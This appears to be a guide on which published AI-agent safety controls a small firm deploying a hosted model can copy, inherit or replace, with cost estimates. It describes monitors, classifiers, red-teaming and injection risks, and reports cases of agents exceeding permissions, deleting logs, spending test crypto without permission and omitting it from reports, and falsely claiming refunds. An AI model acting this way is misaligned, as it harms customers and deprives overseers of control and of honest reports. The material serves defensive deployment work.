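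A small firm could use a monitor that consists of an existing language model and a written instruction, which the Forum describes as relatively simple to set up. If a second review by this monitor cost five cents, the same as a conversation, checking 1,018 alerts would cost the firm about $51 a month. Most of the 1,000 hours would go into finding out whether the reviewer can be trusted, and the firm lacks the data to do that.

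### Volume of data

The example firm has many harmless conversations but very few harmful ones. A second reviewer that keeps 95% of the 18 true alerts a month passes on about 17, and one that keeps 80% passes on about 14. Chance could easily produce a difference of three, so the firm might use the worse reviewer for months without noticing. With a thousand times the traffic, the difference would be 2,700 a month.

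Missed cases are even harder to measure. The firm's monitor misses two harmful conversations a month among the roughly 199,000 it does not flag. An employee reading unflagged conversations at random would find, on average, one harmful conversation in nearly 100,000, which would take about 8,300 hours at five minutes each. The developer's odds are no better, but it can run automated reviewers over a very large sample and have people check what they find.

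Training and testing a classifier takes many examples too. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested theirs on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information about weapons. At 20 harmful conversations a month, the example firm would need about 29 years to collect that many.

Large red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, exist for a similar reason. Serious weaknesses in a well-defended system are rare. In Anthropic's tests of an older version of its classifiers, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or one in about 53,000. They found only one in the newest version, after an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. The example firm's three engineers would need more than 14 weeks of full-time work to match those hours. If they made 1,000 attempts against a system as strong as the older version, they would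 have about a 2% chance of finding a high-risk vulnerability, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the system is secure.

Those tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the defences had already been through earlier rounds of attack. A new support agent probably has more common faults, such as accepting the same damaged-parcel photograph twice, and an afternoon of testing could find some of them. But the firm cannot reproduce the evidence provided by a long search that found almost nothing.

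Some abuse is visible only when someone compares many customers. Suppose one group sends 500 suspicious requests through 100 businesses that use the same model, five through each. The example firm would have to notice its five among 200,000 conversations. The provider has all 500 and can look for what they share. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers* mentions such system-wide monitoring for malicious cyber activity, and OpenAI describes using dedicated threat intelligence alongside its detection systems. The firm cannot see other businesses' traffic, so hiring more analysts would not help. It can, however, search its own refund records, which the provider lacks, for the same claim from several accounts.

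### Authority over the model and its users

OpenAI could act on its concerns about its models because it owned them. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that now connects all of its research inference and can halt it. The system is designed to stop the models' output if the Control Room goes down.

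The example firm can switch off its own agent, which is enough for most of its risks. It cannot control whether the provider's model keeps running, which version the provider offers next, or whether a person it has banned uses the same model through another business. Its staff can therefore follow a guideline to "suspend the model" or "revoke the user's access" only within the firm's own product.

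Retraining raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's August account includes improving the systems that reward a model during training, so that they discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. If the firm's agent keeps falsely telling customers that it has issued refunds, the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions, block the claim in software and complain to the provider, but it cannot retrain the model to correct the tendency.

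Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's examples, and a firm that runs an open model can do it itself. But fine-tuning can weaken the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model. The Forum suggests that developers who offer fine-tuning compare a model's safety before and after it. A small firm that fine-tunes a model therefore takes on another round of testing.

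Dangerous-capability testing, which measures how much harm a model could do with the right tools and access, also depends on authority. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that preliminary evaluations could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September, after further evidence and evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level, the first model to do so. The developer needed more than three weeks to settle the question, so a firm without security researchers has little prospect of settling one like it.

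The firm would also be testing the wrong version of the model, because ordinary customers get the one with its refusals in place. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out, and the Forum notes that a developer might give safety researchers a version with less refusal training so they can assess the risk more fully. Even a correct result would be of limited use to the firm. OpenAI could respond to its finding by strengthening safeguards and limiting Astra's release, but the firm could only change its settings or its supplier. It therefore loses little by reading the developer's results instead of running its own tests.

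Tests of everyday behaviour are easier for the firm to run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. The firm can write a fixed test for its own agent, perhaps 50 difficult refund requests with known correct answers, but only the developer can monitor training.

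### Which barriers are falling

Compute requirements are falling fastest. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The January 2026 system from Cunningham and colleagues checks every exchange with a linear probe, sends only those above a threshold to a larger classifier, and then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It used 3.5% as much compute as the previous-generation system in the same study. If that older system also added about 23%, the new one adds less than 1%.

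At those rates, the example firm would send 11,000 conversations a month to a second stage. If each review cost five cents, the monthly bill would be $550, compared with $10,000 for reviewing every conversation. Because the firm uses a hosted model, it would need a cheap text classifier or a few fixed rules in place of the probe, and it could not assume the same accuracy.

Kramár and colleagues at Google got similar results by using a probe to classify the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap language model. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which does extra calculation only when its first estimate is uncertain.

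OpenAI's 20% figure may still be justified despite these savings, because its investigators follow long sequences of actions through tools and networks, whereas the Anthropic and Google systems look for particular kinds of dangerous request. Probes also have weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

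Access to model internals is getting easier, but only for organisations that run their own models. In November 2026, Khatri released a free library that runs probes inside vLLM, a program for serving a model to many users at once. A probe can stop a response or record a warning in the background. The library comes without trained probes, and its first version supports only a narrow range of vLLM releases, so a small firm would still need labelled examples and someone to maintain the system.

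A model can run many such classifiers without slowing down much. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 at once and kept 97–98% of normal throughput, but the classifiers' accuracy averaged only 80.49% over 24 tasks. If a classifier were wrong about 19.5% of harmless conversations, the example firm would receive 39,000 false alerts a month. Such a classifier could serve as a first filter, followed by a more accurate check.

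Customers of a hosted model mostly get these advances through the provider, which may build better filters into the service without charging more. Data remains a barrier, though a smaller one. Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples that a model generated from written rules, and a small firm could generate examples of refund fraud the same way. It would still need real cases to check whether the classifier works on its customers. Better automated review should also reduce the number of alerts that reach an engineer at night, but someone still has to answer the rest. Even if prices fall, the customer would still have no authority to pause or retrain the provider's model.

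## Controls a small deployer can copy, inherit or replace

A small firm can run most of the controls in deployer guidance, because these controls are part of the ordinary software around the model. The example firm starts with the Frontier Model Forum's list for deployers, adds items from the joint government guidance on agents, then decides what to do with each control.

### Four questions for each control

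1. What harm does the control prevent?
2. Can that harm arise in this product?
3. Who can operate the control?
4. What evidence would show that it works?

If the harm that a control is meant to prevent cannot arise, the firm drops the control. Otherwise, it copies the control if its own staff can run it, or inherits it if the provider already runs it on the firm's behalf. If neither applies, the firm replaces the control with something that serves the same purpose.

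The questions about harm come first because a control's name is a poor guide to whether a firm needs it. The example firm has only one agent, so it doesn't need to authenticate calls between agents, even though that sounds like basic security. Its agent issues refunds even at 3 a.m., so the firm does need a way to stop it at that hour. An on-call team sounds like something only a large company would have, but the firm can use a cheaper method.

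NCSC-NZ and its partner agencies help with the third question by stating the main audience for each part of their guidance. The advice on designing agents is mostly for developers, and the advice on deploying and operating them is for vendors and operators. The example firm builds its own agent on somebody else's model, so it fits neither group exactly. One chapter covers both training models in simulated environments, which the firm cannot do, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version, which it can. The firm therefore has to sort the controls individually rather than by chapter.

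The fourth question applies to inherited controls too. If nobody at the firm can say what evidence supports an inherited control, the firm should plan as though that control were absent.

### The exceptions register

An exceptions register lists every control that the firm has replaced, dropped or weakened. Three entries for the example firm might look like this:

| Published control | Decision and reason | What the firm does instead | Owner | Review |
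|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Replace: three engineers cannot cover every night | A serious alert switches off refunds automatically until an employee has looked at it | Lead engineer | After any month with more than five alerts |
| Monitoring of the agent's internal processes | Replace: the provider does not supply the model's activations | The order software records every tool call and its result | Lead engineer | When the firm changes provider |
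| Authenticated calls between agents | Drop: the firm has one agent | Nothing | Head of support | Before a second agent goes live |

The last column matters because many exceptions depend on a fact that can change, such as the deployer running only one agent. A calendar reminder might come months after the deployer adds a second, so it is better to tie the review to that change.

Each entry also needs a named owner. According to Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* (2026), Australia's National AI Centre advises businesses to make a specific person accountable for every AI system they use. In a very small business, that person can be the proprietor. At the example firm, an engineer who would save work by dropping a control should not approve the exception alone. The head of support could countersign, since the support team deals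 with customers if something goes wrong.

### Agent controls that copy well

According to the Forum, the software and tools around a model can determine how much damage a failure does.

**Narrow permissions.** The firm lists each tool the agent can use, records what data it reads or changes, and removes whatever the task does not require. It then enforces the remaining permissions in the order system. Without this step, the agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program that does something for users they could not do directly. For example, a customer who cannot open a stranger's order on the firm's website could ask an agent with access to every order to show it. To prevent this, the order system should take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any name or account number in the conversation.

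The system should also check permissions at every request. NCSC-NZ and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to it, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

**Separate credentials.** A credential is a key or token that software uses to prove its identity. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own, so that the log shows which agent acted and staff can revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. The example firm creates an account that only the support agent uses, keeps the key out of the model's instructions and replaces the key regularly. The agencies also recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. The firm has only one agent with two tools, so it could reasonably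 omit this control and record the exception.

**Isolated execution.** The support agent runs no code of its own and opens no web pages, so isolating it is fairly simple. The firm puts it on a separate server that can connect only to the model provider and the order system. An engineer then tests that the server cannot reach outside websites or the company's shared files.

**Human approval.** Dynamic Business describes an AI assistant that, without approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. An employee should approve such actions beforehand. NCSC-NZ and its partners say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

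For the example firm, looking up an order needs no approval, but a paid refund is hard to recover. If the agent issues 3,000 refunds a month and 150 of them exceed $100, an employee can approve those 150 in five hours, at two minutes each. Approving all 3,000 would take 100 hours and encourage the careless clicking that the Forum warns about. The approval screen should show the order, the customer's claim and any earlier refunds, because the agent's summary might repeat the mistake that the employee is supposed to catch.

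**Complete action logs.** For each action, the order software records the time, the customer, the model version, the request, the result and the name of any approver. The agent must not be able to edit this record. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, somebody asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

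Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. To catch similar omissions, the example firm can compare the payment company's record with its own log every night and investigate any refund that appears in only one of them.

**Spending limits.** A limit on each refund does not limit the total. The agent pays out about $3,000 a day at the assumed volume, so the firm could set a daily cap of $6,000. Without a daily cap, a fault that issued one $100 refund every second would cost $360,000 in an hour. The cap would stop it within about a minute, after at most $6,000 in refunds. The firm should also cap refunds per order and per customer, because a customer could otherwise avoid the employee approval required for a $180 refund by asking for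 $90 twice.

The firm needs a separate limit on model use. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn of "sponge" attacks, which deliberately use up a system's computing power or API calls. The firm normally spends about $333 a day on the model, so it might have the agent stop at $1,000 and send waiting customers to staff.

The deployer should have a **tested off switch** built into the order software, so that it works whatever the agent does. One setting should block refunds while the agent keeps answering questions about deliveries. Another should shut the agent off and send customers to employees. Support staff should be able to use both without calling an engineer.

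Once a quarter, the firm can turn off refunds at a quiet hour, attempt a test refund, and check that queued refunds have stopped too, because an untested switch may block new requests but let the queue run. It should also practise restoring the last working version of the agent's instructions.

### What a provider's safeguards cover

A hosted model comes with a lot of protection. The developer has trained it to refuse some requests, and often to give the deployer's instructions priority over text from strangers. The provider may also run classifiers on its traffic and suspend customers who break its rules. All of this helps the example firm if somebody asks its agent how to make a weapon.

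These safeguards are much weaker where a judgement depends on facts only the deployer has, such as its refund records or its product's intended age group.

FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, ran into this limit in November 2025 with Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. On 13 November, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Futurism reported that, with GPT-4o, the bear gave kissing tips and, after persistent but simple prompting, explained sexual fetishes in detail. It then asked the user, supposedly a child, which would be the most fun to explore. PIRG also found that the bear gave advice on finding knives and lighting matches. Some of PIRG's tests used a model from another developer, Mistral, so failures in OpenAI's safeguards cannot explain every result.

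OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use its own chatbot. When PIRG asked about toys, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require companies that deploy its models to keep minors safe. OpenAI said it gave those companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toy companies had to use the tools.

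The day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its products, according to Futurism, and began a company-wide safety audit. On 25 November it announced that it was gradually restoring sales after a week of review and testing. MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that FoloToy's website now listed Coze, a ByteDance service, as the bear's AI. The bear was on sale again by 28 November, AFP reported in Malay Mail (2025).

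When PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. This is good evidence that FoloToy had fixed the published failures, but weaker evidence that the bear was safe on topics nobody had tested.

It remained unclear which model the bear used. FoloToy was still advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 2026, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that FoloToy's claim may have been false, or that the company may have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's downloadable models.

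PIRG also tried signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. So a working account doesn't show that the provider has reviewed what a customer is building.

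Asking the four questions would have revealed FoloToy's main gap before the bear went on sale. Sexual content could clearly reach a child, and OpenAI could not see who was holding the toy, so FoloToy had to run the control itself. To show that the control worked, it would have needed test conversations as long and persistent as those a curious child might have. The case also shows that a deployer can lose access to its model within a day. The example firm should know how it would answer customers without the agent, and should repeat its tests before moving to another provider's model, because the inherited safeguards would change too.

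### Replacements for controls out of reach

**Hosted moderation services** are the easiest substitute for a classifier that the firm cannot build. OpenAI has offered a free one to its API customers since 2022. The customer's software submits text and receives scores for categories such as harassment, sexual content and violence. The service would suit a toy company or a shop whose agent receives a lot of abuse. It has no category for a false claim about a damaged parcel, so the example firm would still need its own checks on refunds.

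**Open safety classifiers** are models that anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama Guard labels a message or an answer as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Meta reported that Llama Guard 3, released in 2024, had a false alarm rate of 4% on Meta's own English test. If the firm checked every conversation and got the same rate, it would have about 8,000 false alarms a month. Ordinary questions about deliveries are probably easier to classify than Meta's test cases, but the firm would have to measure that.

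The firm could write its own rules for gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions, without first needing thousands of training examples. The model reads a written policy and a piece of text, then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The firm could forbid the agent to promise refunds outside its returns policy, and change that rule the same day if the returns policy changed.

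In a strict OpenAI test that applied several policies at once, both versions of the model got every policy right for fewer than half of the inputs. OpenAI also cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than the model, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power. The weights are free, but running a suitable rented processor all month would cost about $730, assuming a price of $1 an hour.

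The delay and the false alarms are easier to manage if the firm checks only conversations where money is at stake. With 3,000 refunds a month, a false alarm rate of 4% would produce 120 false alarms, or ten hours of review at five minutes each. Customers would wait for the classifier only when asking for a refund, when a few extra seconds matter less.

Outside testers can do a small part of a large red team's work. The firm might hire a security consultant for two days, or pay a modest reward to anyone who reports a way to trick the agent. Outsiders do not share the engineers' assumptions about how customers behave. PIRG in effect did this job for FoloToy, but it published the results before FoloToy could act on them. The firm should give testers a copy of the system with invented orders, so that a successful attack exposes nobody's data.

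**Narrowing the product** can make a control unnecessary. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, an attacker cannot corrupt its memory over several weeks. If refunds go only to the original payment card, nobody can redirect them to another account. Answering questions about the returns policy with fixed, human-approved text prevents the agent from inventing a promise.

The Forum describes a more elaborate version of this idea called CaMeL. It turns a user's command into code in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot silently take over the command. Building this would be a large project for three engineers, but they can get part of the benefit by having the refund software take the price from the order database, never from the conversation.

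Customers may find a narrower product less useful. Murray and colleagues describe Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel sold in 2015. It chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so it could not improvise an explanation of a fetish, but it also could not hold a free conversation. The restriction did not address other harms, and Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy. For repetitive tasks, NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest considering simpler alternatives to an agent, including dropping tasks of little value. A "where is my order?" button might handle many of the firm's conversations without a model.

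### How a small team tests a control

Fixed rules and model behaviour need different tests. For a fixed rule, an engineer can read the code and try the cases most likely to break it. For the $200 limit, these would include a refund of exactly $200, one of $200.01, a second refund on the same order, and two simultaneous requests. A few dozen well-chosen cases can give good confidence because the software treats similar requests the same way.

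A model may answer the same question differently each time, as PIRG's testers found with the toys. The firm therefore needs many tests and some statistics. Suppose it wants to know how often the agent promises a refund that the returns policy forbids. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is approximately

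*p* = 3/*n*

After 300 tests with no failures, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%.

If every conversation has the same chance of failure, those limits could still allow 2,000 failures a month at 1% of the firm's traffic, or 200 at 0.1%. Running the model costs only $15 for 300 test conversations and $150 for 3,000, but reading the transcripts at two minutes each takes ten hours for 300 and 100 hours for 3,000. The firm would probably run 300 first and automate part of the checking before attempting 3,000.

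One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 tests. The firm should then fix the problem and write new test conversations, since the agent may pass the old ones only because the engineers had them in mind when they made the fix.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testing 30 rewordings of each of ten situations provides much less evidence than testing 300 different situations. The firm can take situations from past conversations, after removing personal details, and include long conversations in which the customer keeps insisting. It should repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

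None of this bounds how often a determined attacker will succeed. The 3/*n* rule describes the failure rate for conversations drawn from the same mix as the tests, but an attacker looks for the rare conversation that fails. At a failure rate of 0.1% per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 varied attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker who learns from each refusal does better. Wording that works can be reused, so a failure rate of 0.1% in testing can become nearly 100% for that person. At that point the firm relies on the daily cap, which limits the loss to $6,000 whatever the attacker writes.

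The Forum's report on frontier mitigations recommends testing controls individually and in combination. The firm could first test the refund software without the model, by sending it requests that a deceived agent might make. It could then test the whole system through the customer's chat window. If the firm ran only the second test, the system might pass because the model happened to refuse, even though the refund software would have paid. Employees who approve refunds need testing too. The firm could occasionally add an obviously false claim to their queue to check whether they read what they approve.

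### The example firm's sorted list

| Published control | Source | Decision | What the example firm does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least access the task requires | Frontier Model Forum | Copy | The agent reads only the logged-in customer's orders | A test customer cannot obtain another customer's order |
| A separate identity for each agent | NCSC-NZ | Copy | The support agent has its own account and key | Revoking the key stops this agent and nothing else |
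| Sandboxed execution | Frontier Model Forum | Copy | The agent's server reaches only the provider and the order system | Attempts to reach other addresses fail |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | NCSC-NZ | Copy | An employee approves refunds above $100 | Staff reject false claims planted in the queue |
| Logs that the agent cannot alter | NCSC-NZ | Copy | The order software writes the log | The log matches the payment company's record |
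| Limits on resource use | NCSC-NZ | Copy | Daily caps of $6,000 in refunds and $1,000 in model use | Test requests beyond each cap fail |
| Interruption and rollback | NCSC-NZ | Copy | Support staff can switch off refunds or the whole agent | A quarterly drill stops new and waiting refunds |
| Training the model to rank instructions by trust | Frontier Model Forum | Inherit | The firm records the model version and tests it with hidden instructions | Test results for the current version |
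| Filters for dangerous requests | Frontier Model Forum | Inherit | The firm relies on the provider for weapons and similar topics | The provider's published results, matched to the model version where possible |
| Classifiers that read the model's activations | Frontier Model Forum | Replace | An open text classifier checks refund conversations | Error rates on labelled past conversations |
| Red teaming | NCSC-NZ | Replace, on a smaller scale | A consultant attacks a test copy for two days | A written report and a retest of each fix |
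| Authenticated calls between agents | NCSC-NZ | Drop | Nothing while there is only one agent | The list of active agents has one entry |

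## Estimating the cost of implementation

The example firm's sorted list contains twelve published controls, nine of which it would have to build or arrange replacements for. Before committing, the firm needs to know how many hours that would take before launch and in each later year.

### From a control to a list of tasks

To make a bottom-up estimate, the firm splits each control into tasks small enough for an engineer to picture doing them, estimates the hours for each task and adds them up. This takes longer than setting aside a fixed share of the AI budget, but it shows which controls are expensive, which the firm needs to know when deciding what to replace or drop.

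"Keep a log of the agent's actions" looks like one job. For the example firm it is at least five:

- Decide what to record and how long to keep it.
- Change the order software so that it writes a record of every tool call and its result.
- Store the records where the agent's account cannot edit them.
- Write the nightly comparison with the payment company's record.
- Test the log with refunds that succeed, fail and repeat.

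Those tasks build the control, but somebody also has to run it by investigating the mismatches, deleting old records and repairing the log whenever the order software changes. The firm should estimate the two separately, since it builds the control once but runs it every year. Over two years, a control that takes ten hours to build and three hours a month to run needs 82 hours of work, about twice as much as one that takes 40 hours to build and none to run.

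### The three-point formula

Engineers asked for a single figure tend to give the time a task takes when nothing goes wrong. The three-point method asks for an optimistic figure *O*, a likely figure *M* and a pessimistic figure *P*. It comes from PERT, a planning technique that dates from a US Navy project of 1958. The expected time is

(*O* + 4*M* + *P*)/6

and the spread, a rough standard deviation, is

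(*P* − *O*)/6

Suppose the example firm's engineers think the log would most likely take 40 hours, but could take 20 if the order software already produces most of the data, or 100 if they have to rewrite part of that software. The expected time is (20 + 160 + 100)/6, or about 47 hours, and the spread is 80/6, or about 13 hours. At $100 an hour, the log should cost around $4,700, and a final bill between $3,400 and $6,000 would be unsurprising.

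The expected time is seven hours longer than the likely time because the worst case is much further above 40 hours than the best case is below it. Software estimates are often skewed this way because an engineer can save only so many hours on a 40-hour task, but an unexpected problem can more than double the time it takes.

Giving the likely figure a weight of four is a convention, and the result is only as accurate as the three guesses behind it. The firm can improve those guesses by asking two engineers separately and by comparing actual hours with the estimate after the first few controls. If those controls took 30% longer than expected, the firm should add 30% to the estimates for the rest.

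### Testing, training, delay and blocked requests

The cost also includes testing and training, beyond the time engineers spend building. Each round of 300 test conversations takes ten hours to read. Everyone who uses the control needs training. If ten support employees each spend an hour learning to approve refunds and use the off switch, the session costs $1,000.

Controls also delay customers, since a refund that needs an employee's approval may wait overnight. If the three engineers can give half their time to the controls, they have 60 hours a week between them, so 240 hours of building holds up other product improvements for a month.

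A wrongly blocked request costs the firm twice, once when an employee reviews it and again if the customer writes in to ask what happened. The monthly time is

requests checked × false alarm rate × (review time + share of customers who write in × time to answer them)

The example firm checks 3,000 refund requests a month. If its classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, each review takes five minutes, and a third of the affected customers send a complaint that takes six minutes to answer, staff spend 3,000 × 0.02 × (5 + 6/3) = 420 minutes, or seven hours, a month on wrongly flagged requests. This estimate leaves out customers who don't complain but shop elsewhere next time.

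### Official estimates for comparison

A small firm has little experience to check its figures against, but governments have published estimates of what it costs a company to meet a standard it did not write.

**Contractor cybersecurity in the United States.** Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), defence contractors must show that they protect government information. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements and Level 2 covers 110. Level 3, for a small group of contractors, adds 24 more. To estimate the cost per firm, the Department of Defense (2024) multiplied hours by hourly rates for each phase of an assessment: preparing for it, carrying it out and reporting the result. It then added the cost of a signed statement of compliance.

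| CMMC cost per firm | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, every year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, every three years | $34,277 | $43,403 |
| Level 2 outside certification, every three years | $101,752 | $112,345 |
| Level 3, building the extra controls | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3, running them, every year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

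At Level 1, the small firm pays almost 50% more than the larger one for nearly the same number of hours. The department assumed that a small firm would hire an outside IT provider at about $260 an hour, while a larger one would use its own staff at less than $100. For Level 2 certification, the outside assessor's fee is only $31,234 of the small firm's bill. The other $70,000 or so pays for the time its managers and IT provider spend gathering evidence and taking part in the assessment.

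The figures for Levels 1 and 2 exclude the cost of implementing the security requirements. The department left it out because earlier contract clauses already required contractors to meet them, by 2016 for the basic set and by the end of 2017 for the larger one. It did count implementation at Level 3, where the requirements were new. At that level, a small firm pays $2.7 million to build the controls, about 300 times the $9,050 it pays for the assessment. The ratio would be lower for ordinary controls, because the extra Level 3 requirements are designed to resist the most sophisticated attackers. Still, a firm starting from nothing cannot treat the Level 1 and 2 figures as the cost of adopting the standard.

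After commenters said its cost estimates for an earlier version of the programme were too low, the department revised them to allow more preparation time, add consultants and outsourced IT, and include benefits in labour rates. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy also filed a letter setting out small firms' concerns about the 2023 proposal, according to its *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024). According to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, the department estimated the cost at about $4 billion a year and concluded that the rule would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities.

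In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated the cost of complying with the proposed EU AI Act at 17% of AI investment (DataGuidance, *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*). Their model adds the cost of meeting the requirements to the cost of proving conformity, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The study expected AI investment of about €66 billion in 2025 (ISACA, *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*), and 17% of that would be about €11 billion.

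Few small firms should expect to pay such a share. The costly obligations apply to high-risk uses, and the Commission concluded that most small and medium-sized enterprises would not be affected, according to *AI Act* by Ireland's Department of Enterprise. To estimate the cost for a firm the rules do cover, Intellera Consulting later applied the same model to a typical small AI provider, using four scenarios and a panel of European firms, according to *The AI Act* by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance.

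The main dispute was over quality management systems, the documented procedures and checks a company uses to control its work. Analyst Ben Mueller's separate estimate for the Center for Data Innovation included the cost of setting one up, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff replied that counting this cost would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. A paper from Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, put the cost at €400,000 or more. For an average small or medium-sized firm with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, €400,000 is 40% of a year's profit. The paper also criticised the study for using a single hourly wage, since AI developers and compliance specialists cost far more than average.

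Both sides may be right about different companies. A medical device maker probably already has a quality system, while a 40-person online shop probably does not and is unlikely to need one on that scale for its support agent.

California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making that require businesses to notify people, let them opt out and explain decisions on request. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for the regulator, estimates the cost to businesses. It assumes that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the work for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, those 240 to 360 hours would cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810.

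For a separate rule requiring risk assessments, the economists allowed 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, an average of the wages of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, for a total of $6,768. They expected later years to cost 15–30% as much as the first. All these figures cover only work that earlier laws did not already require. They noted that a complete risk assessment typically takes months and involves several employees. The economists used their own judgement to estimate the hours for automated decisions, guided by what industry experts had told them about the other rules.

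The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned a rebuttal, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, in which Genest and Williams (2024) objected that the assessment's wages excluded benefits and overtime, which add 30% or more. Adding 30% raises the automated-decision estimate to between about $28,400 and $42,700. They also argued that the assessment counted the programming needed to offer an opt-out but omitted the much larger cost of operating it, because staff would have to process requests, run a manual alternative for every automated decision and answer questions about how the software reached its results.

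The Chamber opposed the rules and had an interest in high figures, but the point about running costs is sound and applies equally to a support agent whose alerts need review. The California Department of Finance (2024) had generally accepted the method. It objected to the projected effects on the state's economy and budget but did not challenge the hours per business.

The regulator then narrowed the rules. Its estimate of the ten-year cost to all businesses fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The rules covered fewer businesses and required less of them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* also attributes the fall to a new assumption that businesses already used a recognised cybersecurity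 framework, as existing law in effect required. That assumption lowers the estimate but does not reduce the work for a business without such a framework.

In its final figures, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that a small business will spend $6,058 to $38,225 initially and $16,377 a year after that. These figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits. The duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet compare the estimate with what businesses spend on them.

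ISED lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its resources but gives no price for certification. A firm that needs the certificate should get quotes from more than one certifier and estimate the cost of its own preparation separately. In the CMMC figures, the assessor's fee was less than a third of what a small firm would spend on certification.

### Why estimates run low

Officials in all three cases left out the cost of work that companies were supposed to have done already. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure the effect of a new rule. But a firm adopting its first baseline also has to pay for the earlier work, so it should treat an official figure as a lower limit until it has checked what the figure excludes.

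This is worse for small firms, because many costs do not shrink with the firm. The example firm's action log would take about 47 hours to build whether the agent handled 200,000 conversations a month or 200 million. Spread over the first year, that work would cost the firm about a fifth of a cent per conversation, and a company with a thousand times the traffic a thousandth of that. A large developer can therefore publish a control that costs it almost nothing per customer without considering what it would cost a company with few customers.

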